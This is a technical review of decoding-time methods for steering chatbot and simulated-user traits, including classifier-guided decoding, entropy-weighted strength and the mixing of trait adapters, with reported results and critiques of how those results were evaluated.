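Best-of-128 selection is a strong baseline for learned control because it chose rewrites by their exact error, without relying on a flawed reward model. It still had more than twice the miscalibration of the trained model, and it needed 128 attempts for every rewrite. The formality and reading-difficulty scores come from fixed formulas, so the trained model may have learned to match those formulas more closely than a human reader would notice.

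Side effects did not improve. The original model's low figure is partly misleading, because the model copied the source text unchanged in 13 percent of cases, and a copy has no side effects. Training ended the copying. Chang and colleagues also tested requests to change both traits at once, and report that training made the model handle them more independently. Before training, side effects averaged 0.22 when the two changes usually go together, such as harder and more formal, and 0.33 when they usually don't, such as harder and less formal. After training, both figures were about 0.32, so the gap closed almost entirely because side effects rose for the first kind of request.

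## How can a classifier guide each word?

Hand-set word weights control question-asking poorly because a word such as "how" has the same weight in every sentence. A trained classifier can instead use the context to estimate, for each possible next word, how likely the finished reply is to contain a question. The program scores each word by multiplying that estimate by the base model's probability for that word, so the developer doesn't have to change the base model.

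### The rule

Let a stand for the trait, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ for the text so far and xᵢ for a candidate token. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of that token in a text that will turn out to have the trait:

P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, a) = P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) · P(a | x₁ … xᵢ) / P(a | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁).

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the program can drop it and rescale the results to add up to 1. With a control strength λ, the rule becomes

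P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, a) ∝ P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) · P(a | x₁ … xᵢ)^λ.

Suppose a user says they cooked pasta, and the developer wants the chatbot to ask a question. The reply could open with one of three words. The classifier gives "What" a score of 0.9 rather than 1 because it could also begin an exclamation, such as "What a treat!"

| First word | Model's probability | Chance of a question | Strength 1 | Strength 3 |
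|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nice" | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.0004 |
| "That" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| "What" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.998 |

Before rescaling, the three products at strength 1 add up to 0.235, which is the share of the model's ordinary replies that would contain a question. With a perfect classifier, the chatbot at strength 1 therefore writes as if it had drawn ordinary replies until one contained a question, but it doesn't have to generate the rejected replies. Every reply then contains a question, so a higher strength only narrows the choice of wording.

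Real classifiers make mistakes, so developers often use a higher strength anyway. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) does not, because a higher strength departs from Bayes' theorem. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) uses strengths above 1 to steer harder. Neither choice lets a developer use λ to set a trait's intensity. A developer who wants questions in half of all replies would do better to apply the rule at strength 1 to a random 35 percent of replies, since 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.235 is about 0.5.

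### Where the trait score comes from

The best-known methods date from 2020 to 2023, and researchers tested them on models far smaller than today's. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain P(a | x₁ … xᵢ) and how much computation that takes.

FUDGE uses a separate small classifier trained on unfinished texts. Yang and Klein cut each labelled text off after every token and gave all the fragments the label of the complete text, so the classifier learned to predict that label from a fragment. When they asked for text about space, the program wrote of a "mysterious ship" that would land on Earth. "Earth" was on their list of space words and "ship" was not, but "ship" made "Earth" likely to follow. Readers judged 75 percent of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 49 percent when the program added a fixed bonus to each listed word. They rated fluency at 4.21 out of 5 with FUDGE and 2.50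 with the fixed bonus.

FUDGE had a smaller effect on style. In translations of informal Spanish speech, it raised a formality score from 0.41 to 0.48 and left the overlap with reference translations almost unchanged. A second model that rewrote the finished translations raised the score to 0.97, but more than halved the overlap because it lost much of the meaning.

FUDGE has to run its classifier on every candidate token, so Yang and Klein scored only the 200 most likely ones. *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) avoids these separate classifier runs by giving the language model a second output layer. The first layer produces the usual logits, and the second scores every token in the vocabulary for the trait in the same pass. In a test on avoiding toxic replies, Director took 0.32 seconds per reply, compared with 0.23 for the unsteered chatbot. FUDGE took 1.99 seconds, even with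 ten candidates per step, because its classifier had 300 million parameters.

Director also steered better in that test, with 90 percent of its replies classed as safe, compared with 63 percent for FUDGE and 61 percent for the unsteered chatbot. But training Director's second layer also changed the base model's weights. When Arora and colleagues froze those weights and trained only the second layer, the share classed as safe fell to 78 percent.

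Arora and colleagues also trained Director to avoid repetition, using labels from a program that marked repeated phrases. Director reduced literal repetition no better than a simple rule that blocks repeated three-token sequences and needs no training. On their repetition score, where lower is better, the unsteered model got 74.8, Director 20.5, and the blocking rule 21.0. Director's texts were shorter, though, averaging 30 tokens to the rule's 44, and a version of Director that had to write 52 tokens scored 36.0.

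A separate scoring layer for each trait takes up a lot of memory. *Semantic Space Grounded Weighted Decoding for Multi-Attribute Controllable Dialogue Generation* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2023) describes DASC, which gives each token one short vector that all traits share. For each trait, a small layer turns the model's current activations into a vector of the same length, and the product of the two is the token's score. Words with similar vectors get similar scores, so a training example containing "nice" also helps the program score "glad". To combine traits, the program averages their vectors. Director added 211 million parameters to a 116-million-parameter chatbot, while DASC reached nearly the same accuracy by adding 64 million.

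GeDi and *DExperts* compare language models instead of training an ordinary classifier. GeDi runs a small model twice at each step, once with a label for the wanted trait and once with a label for its opposite, and applies Bayes' theorem to the two sets of probabilities. This scores the whole vocabulary in two passes and raised the time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, add the difference between two models' logits to those of the base model:

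z′ = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻),

where z⁺ comes from a model trained on wanted text, z⁻ from one trained on unwanted text, and α is the control strength. The subtraction cancels what the two models have in common. If both learned from film reviews, for example, the program can pick up their difference in tone without turning every reply into a review.

### Compared with reranking and conditional training

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods with simpler ones on a Chinese chatbot, steering its emotion, its gendered style and whether it asked a question. In the usual test, they requested whatever emotion the real reply had shown. In a harder test, they took 100 conversations and requested each of eight emotion labels in turn, whether or not the label suited the conversation. Two people rated how sensible the replies were on a scale from 1 to 4.

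| Method | Emotion accuracy, usual test | Sensibleness, usual test | Emotion accuracy, harder test | Sensibleness, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 46% | 3.46 | not tested | not tested |
| Best of 5 sampled replies | 55% | 3.44 | 17% | not rated |
| Conditional training | 77% | 3.46 | 43% | 3.00 |
| Director | 87% | 3.26 | 62% | 2.27 |
| DASC | 86% | 3.28 | 65% | 2.82 |

The unsteered chatbot, which wasn't told the emotion, scored 46 percent in the usual test because the most natural reply often shows the same emotion as the real reply. In the harder test, which removes this advantage, choosing among five samples did little better than the 12.5 percent expected from chance, even though the same classifier chose the samples and measured the results. However, a larger pool of samples would contain the rarer emotions more often.

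Guiding each word gave the best control in both tests but made the replies somewhat less sensible. This problem was worst for Director in the harder test, where its replies were often long, repetitive and illogical. Conditional training was less accurate but produced more sensible replies, which agrees with See and colleagues' finding that its failures are less severe than those of weighted decoding.

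### Varying the strength from word to word

A fixed strength pushes equally hard everywhere, although some positions leave more room for choice than others. After "I'm looking forward", the next word is almost certainly "to", and a strong push towards cheerfulness could break the sentence. After "That sounds", many words would fit. Shin, Kim and Ko (2025), in *ECO Decoding*, therefore vary the strength at each token according to entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

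e = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ.

For three candidates, the entropy is 1.10 if they are equally likely and 0.11 if their probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. In a small DialoGPT chatbot, entropy averaged 3.0 at prepositions and 4.8 at nouns, which supports the idea that grammatical words leave less room for steering.

ECO computes one entropy from the language model's most likely candidates and another from the classifier's scores for them. It turns each into a weight and uses the weights as exponents:

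α = 1 + 1/(1 + e),

P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, a) ∝ P_model^α_model · P_trait^(λ · α_trait).

The formula gives more weight to whichever of the two distributions is less uncertain. A weight is 2 when the entropy is zero and falls towards 1 as the entropy grows. Shin and colleagues describe this correctly at one point, but at another they write that the formula assigns higher weights to distributions with higher entropy.

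All the experiments used greedy decoding, which always picks the top-ranked token. Multiplying both exponents by the same number does not change which token ranks first, so only the ratio of the two weights matters. The effective strength is λ · α_trait/α_model, which always lies between half of λ and twice λ. In the pasta example, if the program rescales the three trait scores to add up to 1 before computing their entropy, the effective strength is 1.12λ. If the model instead gave one word a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, the effective strength would fall to 0.88λ.

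The effect may be even smaller than that modest change. The published formula first puts the probabilities through a softmax, which flattens them because they all lie between 0 and 1. If the software follows the formula as written, at the default temperature of 1, the effective strength would change only from 1.01λ to 0.99λ. The software may apply the softmax to logits instead, which would make the variation larger.

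### How much does varying the strength help?

Shin and colleagues tested ECO on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English conversations labelled with six emotions and four dialogue acts: informing, asking, directing (requesting or suggesting something) and committing to something. The models generated the chatbot's replies, and separately trained classifiers checked whether each reply had the requested label.

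| Chatbot | Method | Trait | Fixed strength | ECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, 176 million parameters | FUDGE | Emotion | 76.98% | 81.03% |
| | Director | Emotion | 79.94% | 82.82% |
| | DASC | Emotion | 74.65% | 75.74% |
| | FUDGE | Dialogue act | 41.07% | 46.42% |
| | Director | Dialogue act | 70.96% | 71.56% |
| | DASC | Dialogue act | 42.59% | 47.17% |
| DialoGPT, 1.1 billion | Director | Emotion | 75.66% | 76.05% |
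| Llama 2, 7 billion | Director | Emotion | 75.43% | 75.66% |

ECO scored higher in every row and slowed decoding by at most 1.5 percent, so a developer who already uses one of these methods loses little speed by adding it. But the gain nearly disappears on the larger models. On Llama 2, it amounts to three replies out of 1,286 test examples. Simply asking Llama 2 for the emotion in a prompt scored 76.28 percent, slightly more than Director with ECO.

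Shin and colleagues give no accuracy for an unsteered chatbot, and the emotion labels are very uneven. Happiness accounts for 74 percent of the utterances that carry an emotion, according to *DailyDialog* (2017), and 72 percent of those in the test portion, according to counts in *Multi-Task Learning for Depression Detection in Dialogs* (2022). If the requested emotions matched those in the real replies, a chatbot that always sounded happy would score close to Llama 2's 75 percent. Similarly, 46 percent of all test utterances inform, so FUDGE and DASC may have done little better on dialogue acts than a chatbot that always informed.

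Results are more favourable on a second dataset, MultiWOZ, which contains conversations about tasks such as booking hotels and trains. ECO raised Llama 2's emotion accuracy there from 65.73 to 68.45 percent. When the researchers steered emotion and dialogue act together, emotion accuracy rose from 59.57 to 65.80 percent and dialogue-act accuracy from 23.90 to 28.87 percent. The dataset had no labels for these traits, so the reference labels came from the same classifier that scored the replies.

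The original motivation for ECO was to protect words that grammar dictates, but that doesn't seem to be the source of the gain in accuracy. In one of the researchers' own tests, they steered both traits on DailyDialog and set the strength from the language model's entropy alone. Compared with a fixed strength, emotion accuracy fell from 80.48 to 79.24 percent, and dialogue-act accuracy fell from 60.65 to 58.63 percent. Only the version that used the classifier's entropy beat the fixed strength on both traits.

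### What a steady grammar score means

Shin and colleagues tuned λ for each method until its grammar score matched the unsteered chatbot's, so the score stayed near 90 throughout the DailyDialog tests on the smallest chatbot. The grammar score is the average probability, according to a classifier, that a reply is grammatical. Matching the scores makes the accuracy comparison fairer, and ECO is also ahead at equal grammar scores in their plots across a range of strengths.

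The grammar score is a weak measure of fluency in any wider sense. It was 90.2 for the 176-million-parameter DialoGPT, 90.6 for Llama 2, which is forty times larger, and 87.3 for the intermediate model. A reply of "That's great!" is grammatical whether or not it answers the user. When the researchers steered two traits with DASC, ECO raised the grammar score slightly while word overlap with the real replies fell from 8.22 to 7.60.

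Three raters read replies that Director wrote, with and without ECO, to ten conversations for each emotion. On a scale from 1 to 5, ECO raised their rating for making sense from 2.75 to 3.15, although it had changed the grammar score by only 0.07. Their rating for showing the right emotion rose from 2.82 to 3.19. These ratings are the best evidence for ECO, because using an equal number of conversations per emotion removes the advantage of always sounding happy. They also suggest that Director with a fixed strength was much less reliable than its 79.94 percent accuracy implies.

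### Looking ahead to the end of the reply

All these methods need to predict from a partial reply whether the whole reply will show the trait. An ordinary reward model does this badly. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) notes that an incomplete word can lower the score of an otherwise promising reply. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes one remedy, controlled decoding, which trains a value function to estimate the final reward from a partial reply. This is FUDGE's approach with a reward in place of a yes-or-no trait.

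Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, calculate the prediction instead of training a network to guess it. The quantity they want is

P(a | x₁ … xᵢ) = Σ P(ending | x₁ … xᵢ) · P(a | whole text),

where the sum runs over every possible ending. A large language model has far too many endings to add up, so they train a hidden Markov model to imitate it. This much simpler model moves between 4,096 hidden states and produces one token from each state it visits. They also restrict the trait classifier to a product of one fixed weight per token. With both simplifications, the program can compute the sum exactly, and decoding takes only about 1.1 times as long as usual.

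Building the hidden Markov model for GPT-2 Large took about 20 hours on one graphics processor, but a developer can then reuse it for any trait. Weng and colleagues trained classifiers for 76 characters, such as Abraham Lincoln and Thor, using roughly 300 question-and-answer pairs per character. Each classifier took about three seconds to train. Text steered by TRACE scored higher than text from a prompt naming the character in the vast majority of cases. But the same classifier steered and scored the TRACE text, so the result mainly confirms that steering raised the classifier's score, as it was designed to do.

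Another limit is that a fixed weight per token favours a character's vocabulary, which changes what the model says more than how it says it. In one sample answer, the steered model was asked how Thor defines freedom and wrote about Loki, Odin and a "mighty Norse god". The answer is about Thor's world but does not sound like Thor speaking. Fixed weights also don't account for repetition, because a word gets the same weight the fifth time as the first.

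*SyRuP* (2026) is closer to what a chatbot developer needs because it steers an assistant towards its system prompt, the standing instructions that often specify the assistant's manner. It adjusts the logits of the most likely tokens using two terms. One term comes from a trained component that estimates how well each token fits the instructions. The other measures how much the system prompt raises that token's logit compared with a neutral prompt. A developer can set the strength of each term separately.

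### Traits that outlast one reply

Emotion and dialogue acts are properties of a single reply. A simulated user's cooperativeness is similar enough for the method to transfer, because each utterance is either on or off task. A classifier could steer each utterance one way or the other, and a program could choose between them at random to reach a target such as 68 percent. The dialogue-act results are the nearest evidence, and they range widely, from 41 to 72 percent. In an English test with eight emotional-support strategies, Zhang and colleagues' chatbot followed the requested strategy in 70 percent of replies with DASC and 52 percent with conditional training.

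Engagement is different because it depends on what the user does next. If a developer trained a FUDGE-style classifier to predict a conversation's final number of turns from each fragment, the labels would introduce the look-ahead bias that Tennenholtz and colleagues describe. A safer classifier would predict only whether the user leaves at the current turn, given the conversation so far.

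## Can separately trained traits be mixed during writing?

A simulated user usually needs several traits at once. Eight traits at three levels each allow 3⁸ = 6,561 profiles, far too many to train a model for each. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained small adapters for single traits and combined them while the simulated user was writing, a method they call Multi-Trait Adaptive Decoding (mTAD). A developer who has a talkative adapter and an uncooperative one can use mTAD to produce a user with both traits, without further training or dialogues that show the two together.

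### Specialised adapters and a joint model

The main experiments use Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023. At each turn, the program gives the model the last four turns of the conversation and a code for the profile. The model first writes an intent, such as "next" or "question", and then what the user says.

Ferreira and colleagues prepared 1,000 training dialogues for each of 17 profiles: a low and a high one for every trait, plus the regular one. A specialised adapter learns from only one profile's dialogues. The joint model is a single adapter that learns from all 17 sets. Only the profile code distinguishes the sets, so this is a form of conditional training.

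Each simulated user then held 100 conversations per profile with a cooking assistant, each limited to 20 turns. The table shows how far the results were from the reference dialogues. Distances are in turns for engagement and in words for verbosity, and lower is better.

| Trait | Low: specialised | Low: joint | Regular: specialised | Regular: joint | High: specialised | High: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
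| Engagement | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2.18 | 0.58 | 2.70 | 2.89 |
| Cooperativeness | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Exploration | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Tolerance | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 2.10 |
| Emotion | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Fluency | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Repetition | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

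The specialised adapters came closer than the joint model in all 16 comparisons at low and high levels, although the difference for high exploration is negligible. Their advantage is clearest for high verbosity, where they were off by 0.12 words and the joint model by 2.10. The joint model's error is about two thirds of the difference between regular and high verbosity in the reference dialogues.

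At the regular level, each method won on four traits, and the joint model was much closer on engagement (0.58 turns against 2.18). Ferreira and colleagues attribute both patterns to smoothing. They argue that a model trained on every profile tends towards the middle, which makes it better at simulating regular users but worse at simulating extreme ones. The results were similar with a second base model, Vicuna 7B, where the specialised adapters won 13 of the 16 comparisons at the extremes and the joint model won seven of the eight at the regular level. A developer who mostly needs to simulate regular users therefore has little reason to train separate adapters.

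The comparison also favours the specialised adapters because every adapter has the same rank, so the 17 specialised adapters together have 17 times as many trained parameters as the joint one. A larger joint adapter might have kept the profiles further apart, but the researchers did not try one.

Some trait levels were hard for both methods. Low tolerance means leaving soon after the assistant makes a mistake, and a simulated user cannot control when the assistant makes one. Low repetition requires new wording at every turn, but language models tend to copy from the conversation so far.

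### Training time and new tasks

The joint model took about 20 hours to train on one graphics processor, and each specialised adapter took about 2. Training an adapter is therefore faster for someone who needs a single profile. Ferreira and colleagues do not state how many adapters they trained, but one for each of the 17 profiles would take about 34 hours, longer than the joint model. Adapters are also faster when a developer later wants to add a trait. Low and high adapters for a ninth trait would take about 4 hours, whereas the joint model would need retraining.

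The researchers trained the simulated users only on recipes, then tested them on 100 do-it-yourself tasks from WikiHow to see whether the traits carried over to unfamiliar tasks. They had no reference dialogues for these tasks, so they checked only whether each measure rose from low to regular to high. It did for every trait with both methods. The specialised adapters covered a wider range than the joint model on every trait except engagement. Their fluency scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.90, compared with 0.64 to 0.72 for the joint model. Their utterances ranged from 3.12 to 7.32 words, compared with 3.48 to 5.15.

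This is a fairly easy test of transfer because the recordings that supplied the phrasings already included DIY tasks, and "next step" works as well for putting up a shelf as for baking a cake.

### How mTAD combines the adapters

At each step, the program computes the next-token probabilities once with each adapter and takes a weighted average:

P(w) = Σᵢ λᵢ Pᵢ(w).

Here Pᵢ(w) is the probability that adapter i gives to token w, and the weights λᵢ add up to 1. The program draws one token from the averaged distribution and appends it to the text, which all the adapters then use to predict the next token. In the main tests, every adapter in a profile had the same weight.

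Averaging dilutes each trait. In an earlier example, a regular user stopped with probability 0.10 at every turn, and a highly engaged one with probability 0.053, for an average of 19 turns. If a developer combines high engagement with high verbosity, and the verbosity adapter learned from users who stop at the regular rate, the average probability is 0.076 and conversations last 13 turns on average. With three such adapters alongside the engagement adapter, the probability rises to 0.088 and the average falls to 11 turns.

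A second version, level-aware mTAD, reduces this dilution. It writes the intent using only the adapters for traits of the whole dialogue, such as engagement, and writes the utterance using only those for traits of the wording, such as verbosity. In the example, the engagement adapter alone now determines whether the user stops, so conversations last 19 turns again.

### Fourteen combined profiles

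Ferreira and colleagues tested 14 profiles, of which eight combine two traits, four combine three, and two combine four. Their baseline picks one of the profile's adapters at random for each turn, much as the Chai app's blend picked a chatbot at random for each reply. The table gives average distances from reference dialogues that the researchers built for the same combinations.

| Trait | Mistral: random adapter per turn | Mistral: plain mTAD | Mistral: level-aware | Vicuna: random adapter per turn | Vicuna: plain mTAD | Vicuna: level-aware |
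|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 2.61 | 2.76 | 2.06 | 3.10 | 3.03 | 2.66 |
| Cooperativeness | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Exploration | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Tolerance | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Verbosity | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 1.26 | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| Emotion | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Fluency | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
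| Repetition | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Plain mTAD barely differed from the baseline. With Mistral, it was slightly closer on five traits and slightly further away on two, including engagement. With Vicuna, it was better on three and worse on four. The level-aware version did better. With Mistral, it beat the baseline on seven traits and tied on tolerance, and the largest gain was in verbosity, from 0.87 to 0.48 words. With Vicuna, it beat the baseline on six traits but did worse on tolerance and repetition.

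These averages include traits that a profile leaves at neutral. None of the 14 profiles changes tolerance, and only two change repetition. The Vicuna losses therefore mostly concern side effects on traits that should have stayed neutral, rather than failures to produce a requested trait.

The level-aware version seems to succeed mostly because it mixes less. In four of the eight two-trait profiles, one trait concerns the dialogue and the other the wording, so each adapter writes its own part and the program averages nothing. With four traits, each part needs two adapters again, and the results get much worse. For the two four-trait profiles on Mistral, the engagement distance is 5.79 turns. Both set engagement to high, and the reference dialogues for high and regular engagement differ by only 6.17 turns, so little of the setting's effect may have remained.

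A developer can change the adapters' weights, but this doesn't remove the dilution. Moving weight from a trait's low adapter to its high one raised the measure of that trait, as intended. Moving weight from the high-engagement adapter to the high-verbosity one raised verbosity but lowered engagement. The researchers rightly present this as flexible control, but strengthening one trait this way also weakens another.

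### Why plain mixing resembles random choice

A general result about combining language models explains why plain mTAD and its baseline are so close. In *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved that averaging several models' probabilities and then drawing a token gives the same distribution as picking one model at random and drawing the token from it alone. If the program picks model i with probability λᵢ, the chance of getting token w is the sum of λᵢ Pᵢ(w) over all the models, which is the weighted average.

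Plain mTAD is therefore equivalent to switching adapters at random before every token, while the baseline switches before every turn. Given the same conversation so far, both methods assign the same probabilities to the first token of a turn. Each turn starts with the intent, so the chance of stopping is also nearly identical, which fits the similar engagement distances of 2.61 and 2.76.

The methods' results diverge only as the utterance gets longer. Suppose one adapter's utterances average 7 words and another's average 4, with constant probabilities of 1/7 and 1/4 of ending after any word. If the program picks one adapter for the whole turn, each with equal probability, utterances average 5.5 words. If it averages the adapters' probabilities at every word, the chance of ending is 0.196 and utterances average 5.1 words. Both methods fall short by a similar amount if the developer wanted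 7 words. The level-aware version avoids this shortfall by having the talkative adapter write every word.

The baseline is also less crude than it looks, because picking one adapter per turn gives the exact average of the adapters' distributions over whole utterances. mTAD instead averages token by token. Ferreira and colleagues reasonably object that the baseline makes a user inconsistent from turn to turn, but a measure such as average words per utterance cannot detect this.

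Fu and colleagues use the equivalence to save time. Running one randomly chosen model per token was 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as running all the models and averaging their predictions. A developer could run plain mTAD the same way if the program samples from the unaltered average. The equivalence fails under greedy decoding, because the average's top token may differ from the chosen model's.

### Do the combined traits show?

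Ferreira and colleagues tested whether a reader would notice the traits by giving GPT-4o pairs of dialogues about the same recipe. One dialogue came from a simulated user, and the other was a reference dialogue with a different level of the trait. They asked GPT-4o which user showed more of the trait, a question that random guessing would get right half the time.

| Comparison | Single trait (specialised adapter) | Combined traits (level-aware mTAD) |
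|---|---|---|
| With the opposite level | 76% | 78% |
| With a regular dialogue | 70% | 62% |
| Average | 73% | 70% |

On average, combining traits seems to do little harm, but the comparison with regular dialogues is more worrying. The judge was right 62 percent of the time, only 12 points above guessing, so it often could not tell a user with a requested trait from an ordinary one.

The low-verbosity adapter's utterances were within 0.17 words of the reference length, yet GPT-4o did no better than guessing at recognising the trait. A terse user in the reference dialogues says only about one word less per utterance than a regular one, which is easy to miss. Engagement was the easiest trait to recognise, at 95 percent for both low and high. Each recognition rate comes from only about 20 comparisons.

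Five volunteers checked the GPT-4o judge on 30 pairs, and it agreed with them 83 percent of the time. But it judged only the specialised adapters and the level-aware combinations, so its ratings don't show whether a reader would notice any improvement over picking an adapter at random.

Mixing traits rarely produced degenerate utterances, which the researchers defined as those that lacked a valid intent or contained stray formatting markers. They found these problems in 3 percent of utterances with single traits and 4 percent with combined ones. If such failures were independent, a rate of 4 percent would affect about 31 percent of nine-turn conversations. The check also misses utterances that are well formed but make no sense.

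All these results depend on synthetic training dialogues. The researchers removed half of the "next" requests from these dialogues because they made up 37 percent of the total. This alone raises the share of every other intent, including stopping, by about 23 percent. The adapters therefore learned from a somewhat different distribution than the one used to score them.

The base models are small and old by current standards. Developers have since made adapters for simulating users with larger models. muset-ai's *PALATE-LoRA*, for example, provides five adapters for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each adapter represents one anonymous person, so it combines that person's traits instead of isolating one to mix with others.

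### Averaging or multiplying

Averaging the adapters' probabilities keeps a token likely if one adapter gives it a high probability, even if another gives it a probability near zero. This is a poor fit for a user who should be both talkative and uncooperative. Multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 favours tokens that are likely under both adapters. The table compares the two rules for three candidate tokens.

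| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Second model | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Averaged | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Multiplied | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

Here the choice of rule makes almost no difference. Suppose the models disagree more sharply, with probabilities of 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01 for the first and 0.01, 0.30 and 0.69 for the second. Averaging gives 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, but multiplying gives 0.07, 0.87 and 0.07. The second token is now by far the most likely because neither model gives it a low probability.

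Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, place both rules in one family:

P(x) ∝ (Σₖ wₖ pₖ(x)^τ)^(1/τ),

where pₖ is the probability from model k and wₖ its weight. Setting τ to 1 gives the average. As τ approaches 0, the formula becomes a product in which each model's weight serves as an exponent. They found that the product consistently beat averaging on a range of text-generation tasks. *When to Ensemble* (2025) tries the same kind of product to concentrate probability on tokens that all the models support.

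Multiplying probabilities one token at a time can still go wrong. Chan and colleagues combined two prompts for the small model GPT-2, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping to get physicists who also wrote. The token-by-token product gave too much probability to "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after both prompts, and too little to "Carl Sagan". They then scored complete answers by multiplying their total probabilities under the two prompts. These scores had a 0.96 correlation with the scores from a prompt that asked outright for a physicist and author, while the token-by-token scores had a correlation of only 0.09. To fix the problem, they grow many partial texts in parallel and repeatedly copy the promising ones, which takes more computation.

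Ferreira and colleagues did not test multiplication. The nearest evidence comes from *Multi-Personality Generation of LLMs at Decoding-time* (2025). Chen, Li and colleagues trained separate trait adapters for Llama 3 8B and had the model play characters. One of their baselines adds the adapters' weighted logits, which is equivalent to multiplying probabilities.

Their own method has the base model propose four tokens at a time. The program accepts a proposal C with a probability proportional to

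Σᵢ αᵢ Pᵢ(C) / P_base(C),

where αᵢ is the weight of adapter i. The chance of writing C is the chance that the base model proposes it times the chance that the program accepts it, so P_base(C) cancels. What remains is the weighted average of the adapters, taken over four tokens instead of one. In practice the program estimates the scale of the acceptance probability as it goes, so it only approximates this average.

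| Method in the role-playing test | Average GPT-4o rating | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.61 | 120 |
| One adapter at a time | 4.07 | not reported |
| Adapters' weights averaged into one | 3.90 | 118 |
| Logits added (probabilities multiplied) | 4.17 | 60 |
| Four-token proposals from the base model | 3.91 | 97 |

Multiplying was rated higher than both kinds of averaging here, and ran at half the base model's speed. The four-token method matched its rating when one of the adapters, rather than the base model, made the proposals. Multiplying can also compound the adapters' faults. On multiple-choice personality questions, the adapters averaged 2.04 on their own, below the base model's 2.81, and multiplying them gave 1.82. The four-token method scored 3.06 on the same questions, but the researchers had tuned its weights on them.

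Merging the adapters' weights before writing begins would take the least computation, since the program then runs only one model. When Ferreira and colleagues tried it, the output ignored the required format and became generic, so they left it out of their results. This does not rule out merging in general, since Chen and colleagues' merged adapters beat the base model. *Personality Vector* (2025) also describes merging five personality traits, which worked better after randomly dropping some of the changes that each trait makes to the weights.

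### Mixing two prompts

A developer can mix traits without training any adapters by running one model with two opposed prompts. Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, did this with models that stand in for human subjects in psychology experiments. They compared a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities with a contrastive rule,

z′ = z_A + λ(z_A − z_B),

where z_A and z_B are the logits under the two prompts. This has the same form as the rule behind the writing sliders of Zhang and colleagues. In the first test, prompt A described a personality trait and prompt B contained irrelevant opinions, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza. The model then filled in a standard personality questionnaire.

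With averaging, the answers tended to jump between extremes as the weight changed. The contrastive rule produced a smoother rise, so Yeh and colleagues used it in most of their later experiments. The three-token example suggests why the answers jump with averaging. If the tokens stand for "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", the average makes "disagree" and "agree" likely and never favours "neutral".

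The name "interpolative" is slightly misleading because most of the tested range of λ doesn't lie between the two prompts. Setting λ to 0 gives prompt A and setting it to −1 gives prompt B, but the range ran from −10 to 0, so most of it is beyond prompt B, away from the trait. The paper reports correlations of 0.69 to 0.83 for the five traits, but it is unclear what they measure, because the table's caption describes rank correlations between the model's answers and target levels, while the text describes ordinary correlations between λ and the trait score.

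A second test measured behaviour instead of questionnaire answers. The model had 100 dollars to share with a coworker, and the researchers varied one trait at a time. The amount it gave away correlated at 0.74 with the setting for honesty-humility, 0.49 with agreeableness and −0.03 with emotionality. Studies of people find the same order. Yeh and colleagues suggest combining traits by averaging the results over several of them, but have not tested this. Averaging would dilute each trait in their method too.

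### When traits overlap

Separately trained traits are rarely independent. In the reference dialogues of Ferreira and colleagues, users with high emotion average 3.82 words per utterance, slightly fewer than regular users. An adapter trained on their utterances therefore also learns to be brief, which works against verbosity in the profile that combines high emotion with high verbosity. The level-aware version can't separate the two traits because both concern wording.

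Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Palette of Language Models*, address this problem for traits that come from prompts. They give the example of combining a formal style with a child's tone. The child's tone also implies informality, so a simple combination weakens the formal style. Leaving out a small correction term, their rule is

log P(x) ∝ [log P_base(x) + Σᵢ sᵢ cᵢ log Pᵢ(x)] / M, with cᵢ = 2 + e^(−Pᵢ(x)).

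Here sᵢ is the strength of trait i, and M keeps the total on the same scale as the base model. The program still multiplies probabilities, but the coefficient cᵢ now depends on the token. It is close to 3 for a token the trait makes very unlikely and falls to 2.37 for one the trait makes certain, so unsuitable tokens receive an extra penalty.

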